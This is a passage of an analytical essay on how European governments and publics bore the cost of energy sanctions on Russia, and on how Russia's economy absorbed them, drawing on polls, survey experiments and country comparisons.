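| 6,000 | €1,500 | €720 | €460 |

In all three columns, the supplier receives 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour. If the household uses 8,000 kilowatt-hours, the German state pays €1,040 of its €2,000 bill, and taxpayers will eventually cover the state's share. Under the German scheme, each further kilowatt-hour the household saves cuts its bill by 25 cents, compared with 12 cents under the cap. Such savings reduce the country's overall loss, because it imports less of the expensive gas.

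Bruegel found that most governments preferred tax cuts and price controls for everybody over income support for people in need. Austria capped the price of a household's first 2,900 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at 10 cents each. Belgium cut value-added tax on electricity from 21% to 6% in 2022 as a temporary measure and made the cut permanent in February 2023. Germany cut value-added tax on gas from 19% to 7%. Measures like these give people less reason to save energy. When Europe is short of gas, the extra demand keeps prices higher for everyone else, including people in countries that can't afford similar subsidies.

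Governments also supported energy companies. Suppliers that had promised customers gas or electricity at old prices had to buy it at higher ones, and some needed state loans or bailouts. Austria, for example, offered a €2 billion credit line to the utility Wien Energie in August 2022. BNN Bloomberg's *Europe racks up 700 billion energy tab as fiscal battle rages* reported that support of this kind brought one of Bruegel's earlier totals to €710 billion.

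Subsidies made the crisis politically easier to bear because they spread its cost over more people and more years. A family with a badly insulated house might have faced an extra €2,000 in a single winter. If the state borrows to subsidise the bill, all taxpayers share the subsidised part over decades. Without subsidies, the losses would have fallen on groups with strong reason to campaign against the sanctions. Rios and colleagues cite earlier research in which concentrated losses led to lobbying, evasion and demands for exemptions, even when the national economy was doing well. Germany's chemical industry was already well organised to make such demands.

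This help also limits what the public's patience shows about its resolve. People who told pollsters that winter that the sanctions were worth the cost were judging a cost the state had already reduced. How Europeans would have reacted to the full bill is unknown.

Shielding voters in this way takes money or the ability to borrow it. Bloomberg reported worries about a "financial arms race", in which countries' rush to protect their own citizens exposed the gap between rich and poor members of the EU. The price effect was largest in Central and Eastern Europe, where most countries are poorer than Germany. In the Brookings podcast, Zachmann said governments had seriously discussed rationing and even closing their borders to gas exports. He thought perhaps the most surprising thing about the crisis was that they kept markets open and agreed that every country should save gas.

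### What "large economic losses" meant

For most Europeans, the losses were a jump in the cost of living. Glassworks, paper mills and chemical plants were hit much harder, as were countries that had bought a lot of Russian energy. The total in euros was very large, but it did not cause mass unemployment or a deep recession.

The oil crises of the 1970s were a harsher test. Moll and colleagues calculate that world spending on oil then rose from about 1.5% to 7% of GDP. Spending on gas rose from about 1% to 3.5% in 2022, so the peak was half as high, and it passed sooner. According to Zachmann, wholesale gas prices rose more than tenfold, but by autumn 2023 they had fallen to two or three times their pre-crisis level. Modern economies also depend less on manufacturing, which accounts for only about a quarter of output even in Germany.

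European governments therefore showed that they could withstand a price shock that was severe for about a year and whose costs they could largely cover by borrowing. Keeping the sanctions became much easier after that winter, because Germany had new suppliers and gas was cheaper.

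## Surveys and country comparisons: whether perceived threat explains the costs accepted

The usual explanation is that Europeans put up with expensive energy because Russia frightened them. For this to be true, the invasion must have convinced them that Russia was a danger to their own countries, and that belief must have made them accept losses they would otherwise have refused.

The first part is fairly easy to believe. In a poll from the first days of the war, published by the German public broadcaster ARD (2022), 6% of Germans called Russia a partner their country could trust and 90% said it was not. The pollster's own report, Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTREND März 2022* (2022), found that 53% thought the government had reacted appropriately. But distrust is different from fear, and it doesn't lead to sanctions by itself. In the same poll, 82% said Germany could not trust China,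 which remained one of its largest trading partners.

The second part makes testable predictions. If fear of Russia made people accept costs, rising prices should have reduced support for sanctions less in countries that felt more endangered. The same countries should have accepted higher costs in 2022 than in 2014, when the danger seemed smaller, and those with the most to fear should have given up Russian energy first. The claim would be doubtful if equally exposed neighbours behaved very differently, or if something else, such as a gas terminal or a change of government, predicted their behaviour just as well. A fair test also needs evidence of fear that doesn't come from the sanctions, because it would be circular to conclude that a country felt threatened from the fact that it gave up Russian gas.

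### What people told pollsters

In Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, people say whether they totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree or totally disagree with each of several EU responses to the invasion, including "imposing economic sanctions on Russian government, companies and individuals". The question doesn't mention what sanctions cost.

In *How polarised is support for Ukraine across Europe?*, Lehne and Zhuang (2026) analysed survey answers from more than 185,000 people from 2022 to 2024. In April 2022 support for sanctions was high across the political spectrum. By October 2024 it had fallen, most sharply on the far right, although clear majorities in most EU countries still backed Ukraine.

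Answers changed when pollsters mentioned prices. Proto Thema (2022), a Greek news site, reported in June on a Eurobarometer survey for the European Parliament in which most people put defending common values such as freedom and democracy ahead of stable prices. But Statista, a data company, notes that 58% were not ready to accept higher energy prices as a consequence of the sanctions, and 59% were not ready to accept higher food prices. Danes, Swedes and the Dutch were much more willing than Greeks and Bulgarians, and people who struggled to pay their bills were less willing than others. These differences seem to follow income more than fear, since Bulgaria is much closer to the war than the Netherlands.

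In German polls from the spring of 2022, support for an embargo on Russian energy depended heavily on the options offered. Clean Energy Wire's *Majority of Germans is in favour of oil and gas embargo* reported a poll for the broadcaster ZDF in which 55% wanted to stop importing Russian oil and gas even if this caused supply problems, and 39% were against. A few weeks later, the same pollster added a middle option of stopping imports only once Germany had largely secured other supplies. Support for an immediate stop was then 28%, according to Agrar-Presseportal, a farming news site. The questionnaire, Forschungsgruppe Wahlen's *Politbarometer Fragetexte April I 2022* (2022), had a separate question on rising prices, so respondents did not have to weigh an embargo against higher bills.

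| Fieldwork in 2022 | Choice offered | For stopping imports at once | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, for ZDF | Ban despite supply problems, or no ban | 55% | 39% against |
| Early April, for ZDF | Stop at once, stop later, or keep buying | 28% | 54% stop later, 14% keep buying |
| 25 March to 6 April, Allensbach Institute | Full energy embargo, or continued imports | 30% | 57% continue |
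| 5 to 10 May, Morning Consult | Sanctions on oil and gas despite inflation, or only without it | 40% | 32% only without higher prices |
| 4 to 14 May, University of Cologne and University of Vienna | Immediate full embargo, after reading a text about it | 52% | 16% definitely against |

The Allensbach figures come from WSWS (2022), a socialist news site that used them to attack German politicians who called for an embargo. The site also reported that 24% agreed with a former president's call to freeze "for freedom". Morning Consult's *Despite Financial Woes, Germans’ Support for Energy Sanctions Is Steady* found almost identical opinions in March and May, so a sudden change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap between the two ZDF polls. Many Germans seem to have wanted both to stop using Russian gas and to do it safely, but had to choose between these when a question offered only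 two answers.

The largest group in the April poll therefore agreed with the government's plan to stop later, although 52% also thought it was doing too little to become independent of Russia. DW's *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (2022) reported majority support for other policy changes, with 53% wanting to keep nuclear power stations open and 58% in favour of buying more oil and gas from Qatar or Saudi Arabia.

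Support then eroded slowly. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Will solidarity with Ukraine fade as winter approaches?* found that 67% of Europeans still backed energy independence in September 2022, down 7 points since March, with support at 60% or higher in every member state. A survey published on the political science site Good Authority as gas prices soared found that energy prices weren't the main reason Germans were losing enthusiasm for helping Ukraine. *Study* (2026), a January announcement from LMU Munich, describes clear support for military aid in five large Western countries, with limits when Ukrainian casualties are high. It does not cover sanctions, so it can't show whether people would accept the energy prices of late 2026.

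### How economic worry affected support

People who worry about the economy support sanctions less, but this correlation could have many causes. For example, someone who votes for an anti-sanctions party may call the economy terrible because the party does. *Economic hardship weakens European support for hard power, but not humanitarian aid* (2025), an anonymised draft paper, uses the weather to get around this problem. Its data come from three Eurobarometer surveys of about 75,000 people in 33 countries between June 2022 and June 2023.

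Cold weather makes people think about heating, and how much it worries them depends on how far energy prices have already risen. The researchers controlled for the separate effects of cold and energy prices, then used only the additional effect of the two together to predict how worried each person was about the national economy. Because people's politics don't affect the weather, any link between this predicted worry and support for sanctions is more likely to be causal.

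A one-step increase in worry on a four-point scale, for example from "rather bad" to "very bad", lowered support for sanctions by 0.43 points, also on a four-point scale. It lowered support for military aid and for financial aid by about 0.5 points each. Support for humanitarian aid and for welcoming refugees hardly changed.

The researchers then compared countries where people see Russia as a serious threat with countries where they don't, using a single index of sanctions, military aid and financial aid. Worry lowered the index by 1.54 points in countries where people see less threat and by 0.16 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, where they see more. The threat explanation predicts this difference, which is the most direct evidence for it.

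This evidence is weak. A fall of 1.54 points is half the width of the whole scale, which is hard to believe, and the weather predicted worry poorly in the less threatened countries. If threat made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this big about 13% of the time. Education mattered more clearly. Worry lowered the index by 0.85 points among people without a college degree and by 0.02 among graduates, a gap that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. The draft also contradicts itself about the mechanism, because its text says that cold weather and high energy inflation together increased worry, while its table gives the combined effect a negative sign.

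A simpler pattern in Lehne and Zhuang's data points in the same direction. They built an index of how closely opinion on a policy follows the left-right divide. They split people into ten groups from left to right, took the gap between each group's support and the national average, weighted it by the group's size, added up the results and doubled the total. If half a country is on the left and 90% of that half support sanctions, while 50% of the other half do, the average is 70%, each half is 20 points from it, and the index is 0.4. The index is 0 when support is the same in every group, and 1 when everyone in one half of the country supports the policy and everyone in the other half opposes it.

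In October 2024 the polarisation index for sanctions was 0.05 in Sweden, 0.15 in Greece and 0.16 in France. Countries where prices had risen faster since 2022 tended to have more polarised opinions on sanctions, but not on humanitarian aid. Poland's polarisation stayed very low even though its inflation was well above the EU average. Fear of Russia may explain this, but agreement doesn't require fear, since polarisation was also very low in Ireland and Portugal, which are about as far from Russia as an EU country can be.

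### Experiments with the cost of an embargo

*Enhancing public support for international sanctions* (Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, 2026) reports a survey of 1,152 Germans and 1,117 Poles, who were asked in April and May 2022 how much national output a full embargo on Russian oil, gas and coal would cost in a year. The average answer in Germany was 14.2%, which is higher than any forecast a German economist or consultancy had published, and the average in Poland was 12.2%. Many respondents were probably guessing, since Germans who had first seen examples of normal growth rates said 9.6% on average and those who had not said 18.7%.

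The researchers then told some respondents what economists expected. Compared with people who got no information, these respondents agreed less that the costs were too high, by 0.4 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and their support for an embargo rose by about 0.4 points. Some respondents also learned how much output Russia would lose, or how much their own country had lost in the pandemic. Neither comparison changed answers further, so people didn't seem to care much whether Russia would suffer more than they would.

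Poles supported the embargo more than Germans did although they expected to lose nearly as much, so expected cost alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Poland's long experience of Russian rule and its border with the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad could explain it, but so could the fact that the Polish government was already preparing to stop buying gas from Gazprom.

*Determinants of Public Opinion Support for a Full Embargo on Russian Energy* (Castanho Silva, Wäckerle and Wratil, 2022) tested a wider range of arguments on 3,251 Germans in May 2022. Each person read a short text about an embargo, with randomly varied content. Some versions mentioned Germany's historical duty, and others mentioned its critics in the EU, government subsidies or rising prices for other goods. Everyone then rated the embargo from 1 to 5.

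Only one of these arguments clearly affected support for the embargo. People who read that most Germans were in favour rated it 3.35 on average, compared with 3.17 among those who read that most were against. Both statements were true and came from different polls, one by ZDF and the other by Allensbach. Warnings of an economic catastrophe seemed to lower support a little, but the effect was uncertain.

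The price argument had less chance of working than it seems, because every version of the text warned that heating would probably become more expensive. The experiment tested only the effect of adding other goods to that warning. More surprisingly, people who read that an embargo could end the war within weeks supported it no more than the others did. Someone who weighs costs against the chance of success should have supported it more. Perhaps they didn't believe the claim, or perhaps they were judging whether an embargo was right rather than whether it would work.

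Neither experiment directly tested the threat explanation, which would require telling some people that Russia endangered their own country and others that it did not. Participants also did not have to pay anything. E-International Relations, an academic website, points out that most surveys mention costs only after people have said they support sanctions, which may overstate their willingness to pay. Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko tried to get closer to real behaviour by offering respondents a dull task, finding certain numbers on a page, that would earn €0.20 per page for a group campaigning against Russian energy. Respondents who had learned that an embargo would be cheaper than they thought were no more willing to do the task.

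### The same countries in 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in March 2014 and then backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The EU first responded with visa bans and asset freezes. It did not restrict Russian state banks' access to European capital, or sales of arms and some oil technology, until the end of July, after a Russian missile had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over separatist territory, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch. A year later, European energy companies agreed with Gazprom to build Nord Stream 2.

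Europe was slightly more dependent on Russian gas in 2022 than in 2014, and gas was several times more expensive. If cost alone had determined Europe's response to the full-scale invasion, it would have been weaker than in 2014, but the EU froze Russia's central bank reserves within a week. The offence, or how Europeans saw it, had changed.

Several things changed at once in 2022. Russia tried to take Kyiv and overthrow an elected government. The United States had spent months sharing intelligence and preparing sanctions with its allies. Ukraine fought back, which gave outsiders a reason to think help would not be wasted. Any of these could have produced a stronger response even if Europeans had felt just as safe as before.

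The best reason to think fear was part of the motive is that European states also made decisions that outrage doesn't explain. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 after decades outside the alliance, and Germany announced a special fund of €100 billion for its armed forces three days after the invasion. None of the three had done anything comparable after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A state that is only angry about an attack on another country has no need to change its own defences. In September 2022, the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, described European politicians in government as having "belatedly" understood Putin's strategy.

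Outrage probably mattered as well. The killing of European airline passengers pushed the EU to impose tougher sanctions in 2014, although it hardly changed the military danger to the EU. Although Russia seemed more dangerous in 2022 than in 2014, the EU left gas out of its sanctions both times.

### Countries that had the same war and chose differently

At the extremes, a country's distance from Russia is a fair guide to how quickly it gave up Russian gas, but it is a poor guide in between, so fear does not explain everything.

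| Country | Other ways to get gas in early 2022 | What happened to its Russian gas |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Its own LNG terminal | Stopped buying in April 2022 |
| Poland | LNG terminal, and a pipeline from Norway due that autumn | Refused to pay in roubles; Russia cut it off in April 2022 |
| Germany | Pipelines from its neighbours | Rejected an embargo; Russia cut it off by the end of August 2022 |
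| Czechia | Pipelines through Germany | Leased space at a Dutch LNG terminal in 2022 |
| Austria | Pipelines from its neighbours, and very large gas stores | Bought until Gazprom stopped deliveries in November 2024 |
| Slovakia | Pipelines from its neighbours | Still buys, and has challenged the EU ban in court |
| Hungary | Pipelines from its neighbours | Still buys |
| Belgium, France, Spain | Large LNG terminals | Still buy Russian LNG |

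**Lithuania and Poland** fit the threat explanation best. Both had treated Russian gas as a danger for years. Lithuania opened a liquefied natural gas terminal at Klaipėda in 2014, and Poland opened one at Świnoujście soon afterwards. Because fear of relying on Russia was one reason these countries had other gas, it is difficult to separate the effect of the fear from the effect of the supply. They had also paid part of the cost before the war, so estimates of the losses in 2022 leave that part out.

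The Baltic states still paid heavily in 2022. Inflation passed 20% in all three that summer, the highest rates in the euro area, and their governments went on demanding tougher sanctions. Public opinion was less uniform. In Latvia, which has a large Russian-speaking minority, support for sanctions was particularly weak on the left, although Latvian opinion became less polarised between 2022 and 2024.

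**Czechia and Slovakia** were one country until 1993, and Soviet-led troops occupied it in 1968. Both are landlocked and relied on Russia for almost all their gas and much of their oil. Czechia helped pay for more capacity on an oil pipeline from Italy and stopped importing Russian crude in 2025, while Slovakia is still trying to keep its Russian supplies. Politics can explain this difference, but geography, history and dependence can't. Slovakia's earlier government had given Ukraine fighter jets. Robert Fico returned as prime minister in October 2023 after promising to end military aid, and soon began resisting sanctions.

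Czech policy may be less secure than it looks. Lehne and Zhuang found that opinion on sanctions polarised most in Austria, Czechia and Slovakia, while the three governments adopted different policies.

**Austria** still got more of its gas from Russia than from anywhere else in early 2024, as Pichler and colleagues point out. It is neutral, outside NATO, and has no border with Russia. Its government prepared for a cut-off, and in June 2022 it told the country's largest power company to reopen a closed coal plant, but it didn't make companies stop buying Russian gas. Austria uses 2.3% of the EU's gas and has almost 9% of the EU's gas storage, so it could withstand a sudden stop better than its dependence suggests. The trade ended when Gazprom stopped deliveries in a payment dispute with the energy company OMV.

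Hungary borders Ukraine, and Soviet troops crushed an uprising there in 1956, yet its government asked Moscow for more gas in the summer of 2022, while Gazprom was closing the pipeline to Germany. Proximity and history were not enough to make Hungarians fear Russia and firmly oppose it. Orbán and the media close to him blamed the sanctions for high prices, so Hungarians may have felt less threatened partly because their leaders told them there was less to fear.

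Oana, Moise and Truchlewski (2025), in *Demand-side constraints on European solidarity for energy sanctions*, ran a survey experiment in seven EU countries and found that the publics broadly agreed on energy sanctions, except in Hungary. Divisions were sharper within countries, between parties, income groups and people with different ideas of national identity. If most publics wanted roughly the same thing, differences between their governments' policies must come largely from something other than public opinion.

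Belgium, France and Spain kept buying Russian LNG even though their ports and LNG terminals made it easier to replace than Slovakia's pipeline gas. Access to substitutes therefore doesn't fully expline which countries kept buying. The three continued because the trade was legal, some of their companies had long-term contracts, and few voters noticed. Distance from Russia may have made their governments less eager to stop the trade, but all three supported every round of sanctions.

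### Weighing the other explanations

In June 2022, Germany agreed to give up most Russian oil but kept Russian gas, which was harder to replace. The threat from Russia was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the cost of substitutes, not from fear. A higher perceived threat may lead a government to accept higher costs, but the size of those costs still affects its decision.

Governing parties explain much of what happened after 2022, especially in Slovakia, but they don't always matter. Before Italy's election in September 2022, the Carnegie Endowment expected a right-wing coalition that included two pro-Russian parties to win, and thought governments across Europe would struggle to justify their support for Ukraine. The coalition won and kept the sanctions. Its leader, Giorgia Meloni, supported Ukraine, and Italy had much to lose from a quarrel with its EU partners.

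Parties may also influence how threatening Russia looks to their voters. All six Swedish parties that mentioned Russia in their 2022 manifestos supported sanctions, as did Swedish voters across the political spectrum. In France, the far-right Rassemblement National proposed an alliance with Russia on some issues, and support for sanctions fell most on the far right. Lehne and Zhuang can't tell whether the party led its voters or followed them. If parties lead, they partly determine how threatened voters feel, and a government can create some of the resolve it later relies on.

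Moral outrage is harder to rule out. The arguments that Germany had a historical duty and that its energy payments helped to finance the war had no effect in the German experiment, but most Germans had probably heard them by May 2022, so repeating them couldn't show how much they already mattered. Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko cite earlier research in which moral reasons counted for more when sanctions cost the country imposing them little. This fits the weather study, where economic worry reduced support for sanctions but not for refugees. Outrage seems to explain Europe's generosity to Ukrainians better than its tolerance for high energy prices.

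Allies influenced governments. Before the invasion, President Biden said publicly, with Scholz beside him, that Nord Stream 2 would not go ahead if Russia attacked. Ordinary Germans seemed to care less what allies thought, since reading that the rest of the EU accused Germany of blocking an embargo didn't change their minds. By 2026 the pressure from Washington had reversed. After the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the United States suspended its sanctions on Russian oil for 30 days. OSW's *A new Ostpolitik?* (2026) reports that Germany criticised the suspension and kept its own restrictions, although it had an excuse to relax them and energy was expensive.

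Germans also had new reasons to feel threatened by then. OSW mentions sabotage and more than 1,300 drone flights over critical infrastructure, many of which the security services attributed to Russia. The government's position could change, however. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has ruled out a return to business as usual but occasionally suggests that cooperation with Russia could resume one day if there is peace.

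Russia's supply cuts limit what any of these comparisons can show. Lithuania chose to stop buying Russian gas and Germany did not, but from September 2022 neither was buying it by pipeline. The high bills that followed don't show how much cost German voters would have chosen to bear. The cuts also made Russia look more dangerous, so some of the fear resulted from the energy crisis and can't have caused it.

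Perceived threat is therefore a good explanation for why Lithuania and Poland prepared early, and a plausible one for why Europe did more in 2022 than in 2014 and why Germany kept its sanctions in 2026. It doesn't explain why Germany gave up oil before gas, why Czechia and Slovakia diverged, or why Spain kept unloading Russian cargoes. Nobody has measured how much extra cost a country will accept for a given increase in perceived threat. The study that came closest found a difference in the expected direction, but it could have been due to chance.

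## Evidence from Russia: how the target absorbed the sanctions

European governments accepted their losses partly because they hoped that Russia would lose more. In the first weeks of the war this looked likely. Drezner recalls in *Lose-Lose* that the rouble fell from 75 to the dollar before the invasion to 143, Muscovites queued at cash machines, and forecasters expected the economy to shrink by 10–15% within a year. It shrank by about 1%. Almost five years after the invasion, Russia is poorer than it might have been, but it is still at war.

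### The Russian economy from 2022 to 2026

*Down But Not Out*, a study by the American research organisation CSIS, cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that Russian output fell by 1.2% in 2022 and grew by 3.6% in 2023. Growth peaked in 2024 and then slowed.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4.1% | 1% | 0.5–1.0% (forecast) |
| Federal oil and gas revenue, trillion roubles | 11.2 | 8.5 | 7.6 (forecast) |
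| Central bank's interest rate, end of year | 21% | 16% | 14% (October) |

Interfax's *Росстат отметил рост ВВП РФ в III квартале на 1,0%* (2026) reports that Russia's GDP was 0.2% lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, then 1.3% and 1.0% higher in the next two. The first quarter had three fewer working days than in 2025 and the second had three more, so the third-quarter figure is the clearest. Consumer spending accounted for much of the growth. Vedomosti's *Потребительский спрос стал драйвером экономического роста в III квартале* (2026) lists a 4.2% rise in retail sales and a 2.7% fall in mining, which includes oil and gas.

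Inflation is still well above the central bank's 4% target. It was 8.2% in October 2025, according to Bank of Russia figures, and 6.8% in October 2026, according to RTTNews' *Russia Keeps Interest Rate Unchanged* (2026). Petrol prices have risen by 21% since January because Ukrainian drones have hit many refineries, according to cash.ch's *Russische Zentralbank scheut Leitzinssenkung* (2026).

Russia's government planned a budget deficit of 1.6% of GDP for 2026. Denar, a news site in North Macedonia, reports that the finance ministry now expects 3.2%, or 7.3 trillion roubles. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, had put the 2025 deficit at up to 2.6%.

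Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24% in 2025, according to SANA's *ارتفاع إيرادات روسيا من النفط والغاز 45 بالمئة خلال تشرين الثاني الماضي* (2026), a Syrian news agency report based on Reuters. Sanctions contributed to the fall. *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026), by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, describes how American measures in October 2025 disrupted the Russian oil industry during a global oil glut. By early 2026 Russia was selling Urals, its main export crude, at a discount of almost $30 a barrel, according to a Bank of Finland forecast reported in Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän kasvu hyytyy 0,5 prosenttiin* (2026). In January the federal deficit reached 1.7 trillion roubles, the largest on record for that month (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and Talalaievskyi, *Russia Chartbook*, 2026).

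The war with Iran then lifted oil prices. Hilgenstock and colleagues estimate that Russia's oil export earnings rose from $10.4 billion a month in January and February to $20.5 billion a month in March to May. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that the American suspension of oil sanctions that spring also made the oil easier to sell. Even so, the state's oil and gas revenue for January to September was 17% lower than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes this to Ukrainian attacks, which reduced production and exports, and to a stronger rouble, which reduced the rouble value of each dollar of oil income. Kommersant attributes it to low prices in the first two months. By the end of November the gap had narrowed to 10%. Sanctions were therefore only one of several reasons for the weak revenue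 of 2026, and probably not the main one after February.

### How far to trust the figures

Itskhoki and Ribakova warn readers in *The Economics of Sanctions* to treat the Kremlin's upbeat statistics with great caution. Russia classified much of its economic data soon after the invasion. Economists can partly reconstruct its trade from the records of its trading partners, but they have no such check on Russian prices or factory output.

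Small errors in measuring inflation matter most when growth is low. If the money value of Russian output rises by 8% and statisticians report inflation of 7%, they will announce growth of about 1%. If prices actually rose by 9%, the economy shrank by about 1%. An error of that size would hardly change the picture of 2023, but it could mean that the modest growth reported for 2026 was really a recession. Official estimates already differ, with the statistics agency reporting 1.0% growth for the third quarter of 2026 and the economy ministry 0.6%.

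Even accurate GDP figures would make a wartime economy look healthier than it is. A tank adds to GDP when the factory builds it, and GDP doesn't fall when a drone destroys it a month later. For this reason, the Bank of Finland expects war-related investment to do little for future growth. Still, Itskhoki and Ribakova write that most economists accept that the Russian economy stabilised after the first shock.

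### How Russia absorbed the shock

High energy prices gave Russia the money to get through 2022. A supplier that cuts its sales by 40% while the price triples earns 80% more. Russia sold less gas to Europe at very high prices and kept exporting oil, whose price had risen partly because traders expected sanctions. Meanwhile, Russian imports collapsed as Western companies stopped selling to Russia. As a result, Russia's current account surplus, roughly what it earned abroad minus what it spent there, reached $238 billion, more than double the previous record. The surplus supplied the foreign currency Russia needed to steady its banks, but it wasn't a sign of a healthy economy, since it arose partly because Russians couldn't buy the goods they wanted.

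By the end of 2022 Russia had redirected most of its energy sales to China and to largely new customers in India and Turkey. It had to offer discounts on its oil, which peaked at about $30 a barrel and later shrank to $10. Indian refiners could legally turn Russian crude into diesel and sell it to the countries that had imposed the sanctions. Itskhoki and Ribakova call India the biggest beneficiary.

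Russia assembled a *shadow fleet* to carry this oil, using tankers whose owners, managers and insurers are all outside the reach of the sanctioning countries. The price cap binds only Western companies, so these tankers can carry oil sold at any price. By 2024 more than 90% of Russian crude travelled without the involvement of G7 companies. The United States began blacklisting individual tankers, which made each replacement more expensive, but CSIS judges that this came too late to affect the financing of Russia's shift to a war economy.

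Russia also changed its oil tax. The old tax depended on the price exporters reported, so a company that reported a large discount paid less. The new tax depends on the world price and the amount produced. CSIS concludes that the reported discounts had reflected the tax system more than Russia's actual earnings, so early estimates of the price cap's success were probably too high.

Sanctioned goods reached Russia through *parallel imports*, in which a trader in a third country buys a product and sends it on without the maker's approval. Russian imports returned to their pre-war value within a year. China was the largest exporter of computer chips to Russia in 2022–23, and Turkey became one of the main ones although it didn't make the chips. Russian buyers pay more for these goods and sometimes get worse ones, so the value of imports recovered more than their quantity and quality did.

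Capital controls kept money in the country. On 28 February 2022 the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20% to encourage savers to hold roubles. The government restricted transfers abroad and temporarily closed the stock market. Foreign companies had to leave their dividends and the proceeds of any sale in special "type-C" accounts inside Russia. CSIS argues that foreign investors in effect paid for the West's freeze on Russian reserves. The sanctions also helped keep money in, because European banks that turned Russian depositors away left them with few places to send their savings. Russia did not suffer a loss of reserves like China's in 2015, when investors lost confidence in the Chinese currency and China's central bank lost about $1 trillion.

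War spending then replaced lost demand. Before the invasion, a fiscal rule had made the government save any income it earned from oil prices above a set level in a National Wealth Fund. The government suspended the rule and spent almost all of that income. Itskhoki and Ribakova put the war-related stimulus at nearly 10% of GDP. Arms factories raised pay to attract workers, other employers had to match them, and real wages rose by 8.7% in 2024. CSIS describes Russia as "mortgaging its future" for this growth. The fund's liquid assets have fallen from 6.5% of GDP before the war to 1.8%, and the labour ministry predicts a shortage of 2.4 million workers by 2030.

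### What Russia lost

Gas was the largest loss that Russia couldn't replace. Its annual pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by 127 billion cubic metres between 2021 and 2024. LNG exports rose by only 5 billion and sales to China by 17 billion, which left about 105 billion without a buyer. Negotiations over Power of Siberia 2, a second large pipeline to China, had stalled. Drezner expects the pipelines needed to replace the European market to take at least a decade to build. Gazprom, once among the world's most profitable companies, now loses money.

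Europe's losses from gas peaked within a year, while Russia earned more at first but will keep losing money for many years. The delay in Russia's losses may be one reason they had so little influence on Moscow in 2022, when they could still have changed the course of the war.

The sanctions also froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. In 2025 the EU made the freeze on its share, €210 billion, indefinite. Itskhoki and Ribakova estimate that Russia spends about $150 billion a year on the war, so the frozen money would cover about two years. Russia has kept fighting without it by running down other savings and borrowing at home.

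Technology became scarcer and more expensive for Russia, but Russia never lost access to it. Between 70% and 90% of the components in Russian weapons come from the sanctioning countries. Drezner considers export controls on precision machine tools and chips the most successful part of the sanctions, because Russia has not managed to import as many as it needed before the war. Iran and North Korea filled some of the gap with drones and artillery. Civilian firms had no such help, and the Bank of Finland's *BOFIT-ennuste* (2026) describes civilian production as withering while the state protects investment in the arms industry.

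### Itskhoki and Ribakova on weighing the costs

Itskhoki and Ribakova start from a standard formula for what a country gains from trade, which is also what it would lose if all its trade stopped:

Loss = 1 − *d*<sup>1/*e*</sup>

Here *d* is the share of spending that goes on domestic goods, and *e* measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic ones. If a country spends 80% of its income at home and *e* is 4, it would lose 5.4% of its income. If foreign goods are hard to replace and *e* is 1, it would lose 20%. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

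A larger economy loses proportionally less from sanctions, because the same trade is a smaller part of its income. The EU's GDP is about ten times Russia's, so by this rule a measure that cost Russia 5% of its income would cost the EU about 0.5%. The rule fails for products that the larger side can't easily replace, such as gas in 2022. A target's total trade also matters more than whom it trades with, so sanctions lose much of their force if third countries replace the senders as trading partners. The Western economies produced more than 75% of world output during the Cold War and now produce less than 60%, which leaves a target more alternatives.

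The third consequence is that blocking a target's exports does the same long-run damage as blocking its imports only if everyone expects the sanctions to be permanent. Some European policymakers justified sparing Russian energy by arguing that the two are equivalent, because a country gains nothing from exporting if it can never spend the money. But if Russia expects the sanctions to end, it can save its export earnings and buy later. In the meantime the unspent foreign currency strengthens the rouble and protects the banks.

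In 2022 the sanctions on Russia's banks and on its imports therefore worked against each other. Western governments froze the central bank's reserves to cause a financial crisis, then stopped Russians from spending the currency that oil and gas were bringing in. Countries are most vulnerable to such a crisis if they run deficits, owe a lot abroad and borrow heavily in dollars at home, and Russia did none of these. Itskhoki and Ribakova recommend the opposite mix, with swift financial sanctions, a broad embargo on Russia's exports and a narrow ban on its imports of goods with military uses. They conclude that the West missed an opportunity by not quickly embargoing Russian energy, because an embargo would have cut off foreign currency while depositors were already running on the banks.

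There is good evidence that an embargo would have caught Russia unprepared. According to CSIS, the Kremlin never expected to lose its Western customers and had not prepared its transport, taxes or financial system for that loss. The shadow fleet and the Indian customers came later. The fall in revenue in the winter of 2025–26 also suggests that oil sanctions can hurt the Russian budget.

But the world had a surplus of oil that winter, whereas in March 2022 the market was tight. Drezner thinks sanctions on Russian oil would have disrupted it severely then and had a "catastrophic effect" on Europe. Russia might have sold fewer barrels at higher prices and lost little. Europe would also have had to act fast, since Russian markets were already calming by April, before the EU had proposed its oil ban. A gas embargo alone would have done less than the German debate implied, because Russia earned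 more from oil and used gas mainly for political influence. Itskhoki and Ribakova admit that certainty is impossible here. An immediate embargo on both fuels would probably have deepened the financial crisis, but nobody can say whether it would have shortened the war.

### Three aims, three verdicts

Whether the sanctions worked depends on which aim they are measured against, and Western governments changed their aim during the first months.

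The sanctioning governments' first aim was to deter the invasion, but their warnings in late 2021 failed. Itskhoki and Ribakova think the earlier sanctions of 2014 probably helped persuade Russia not to advance further into Ukraine that year. Drezner finds this hard to verify and notes that any such effect was temporary. The sanctions may also have discouraged other states from seizing territory, though nobody can check this.

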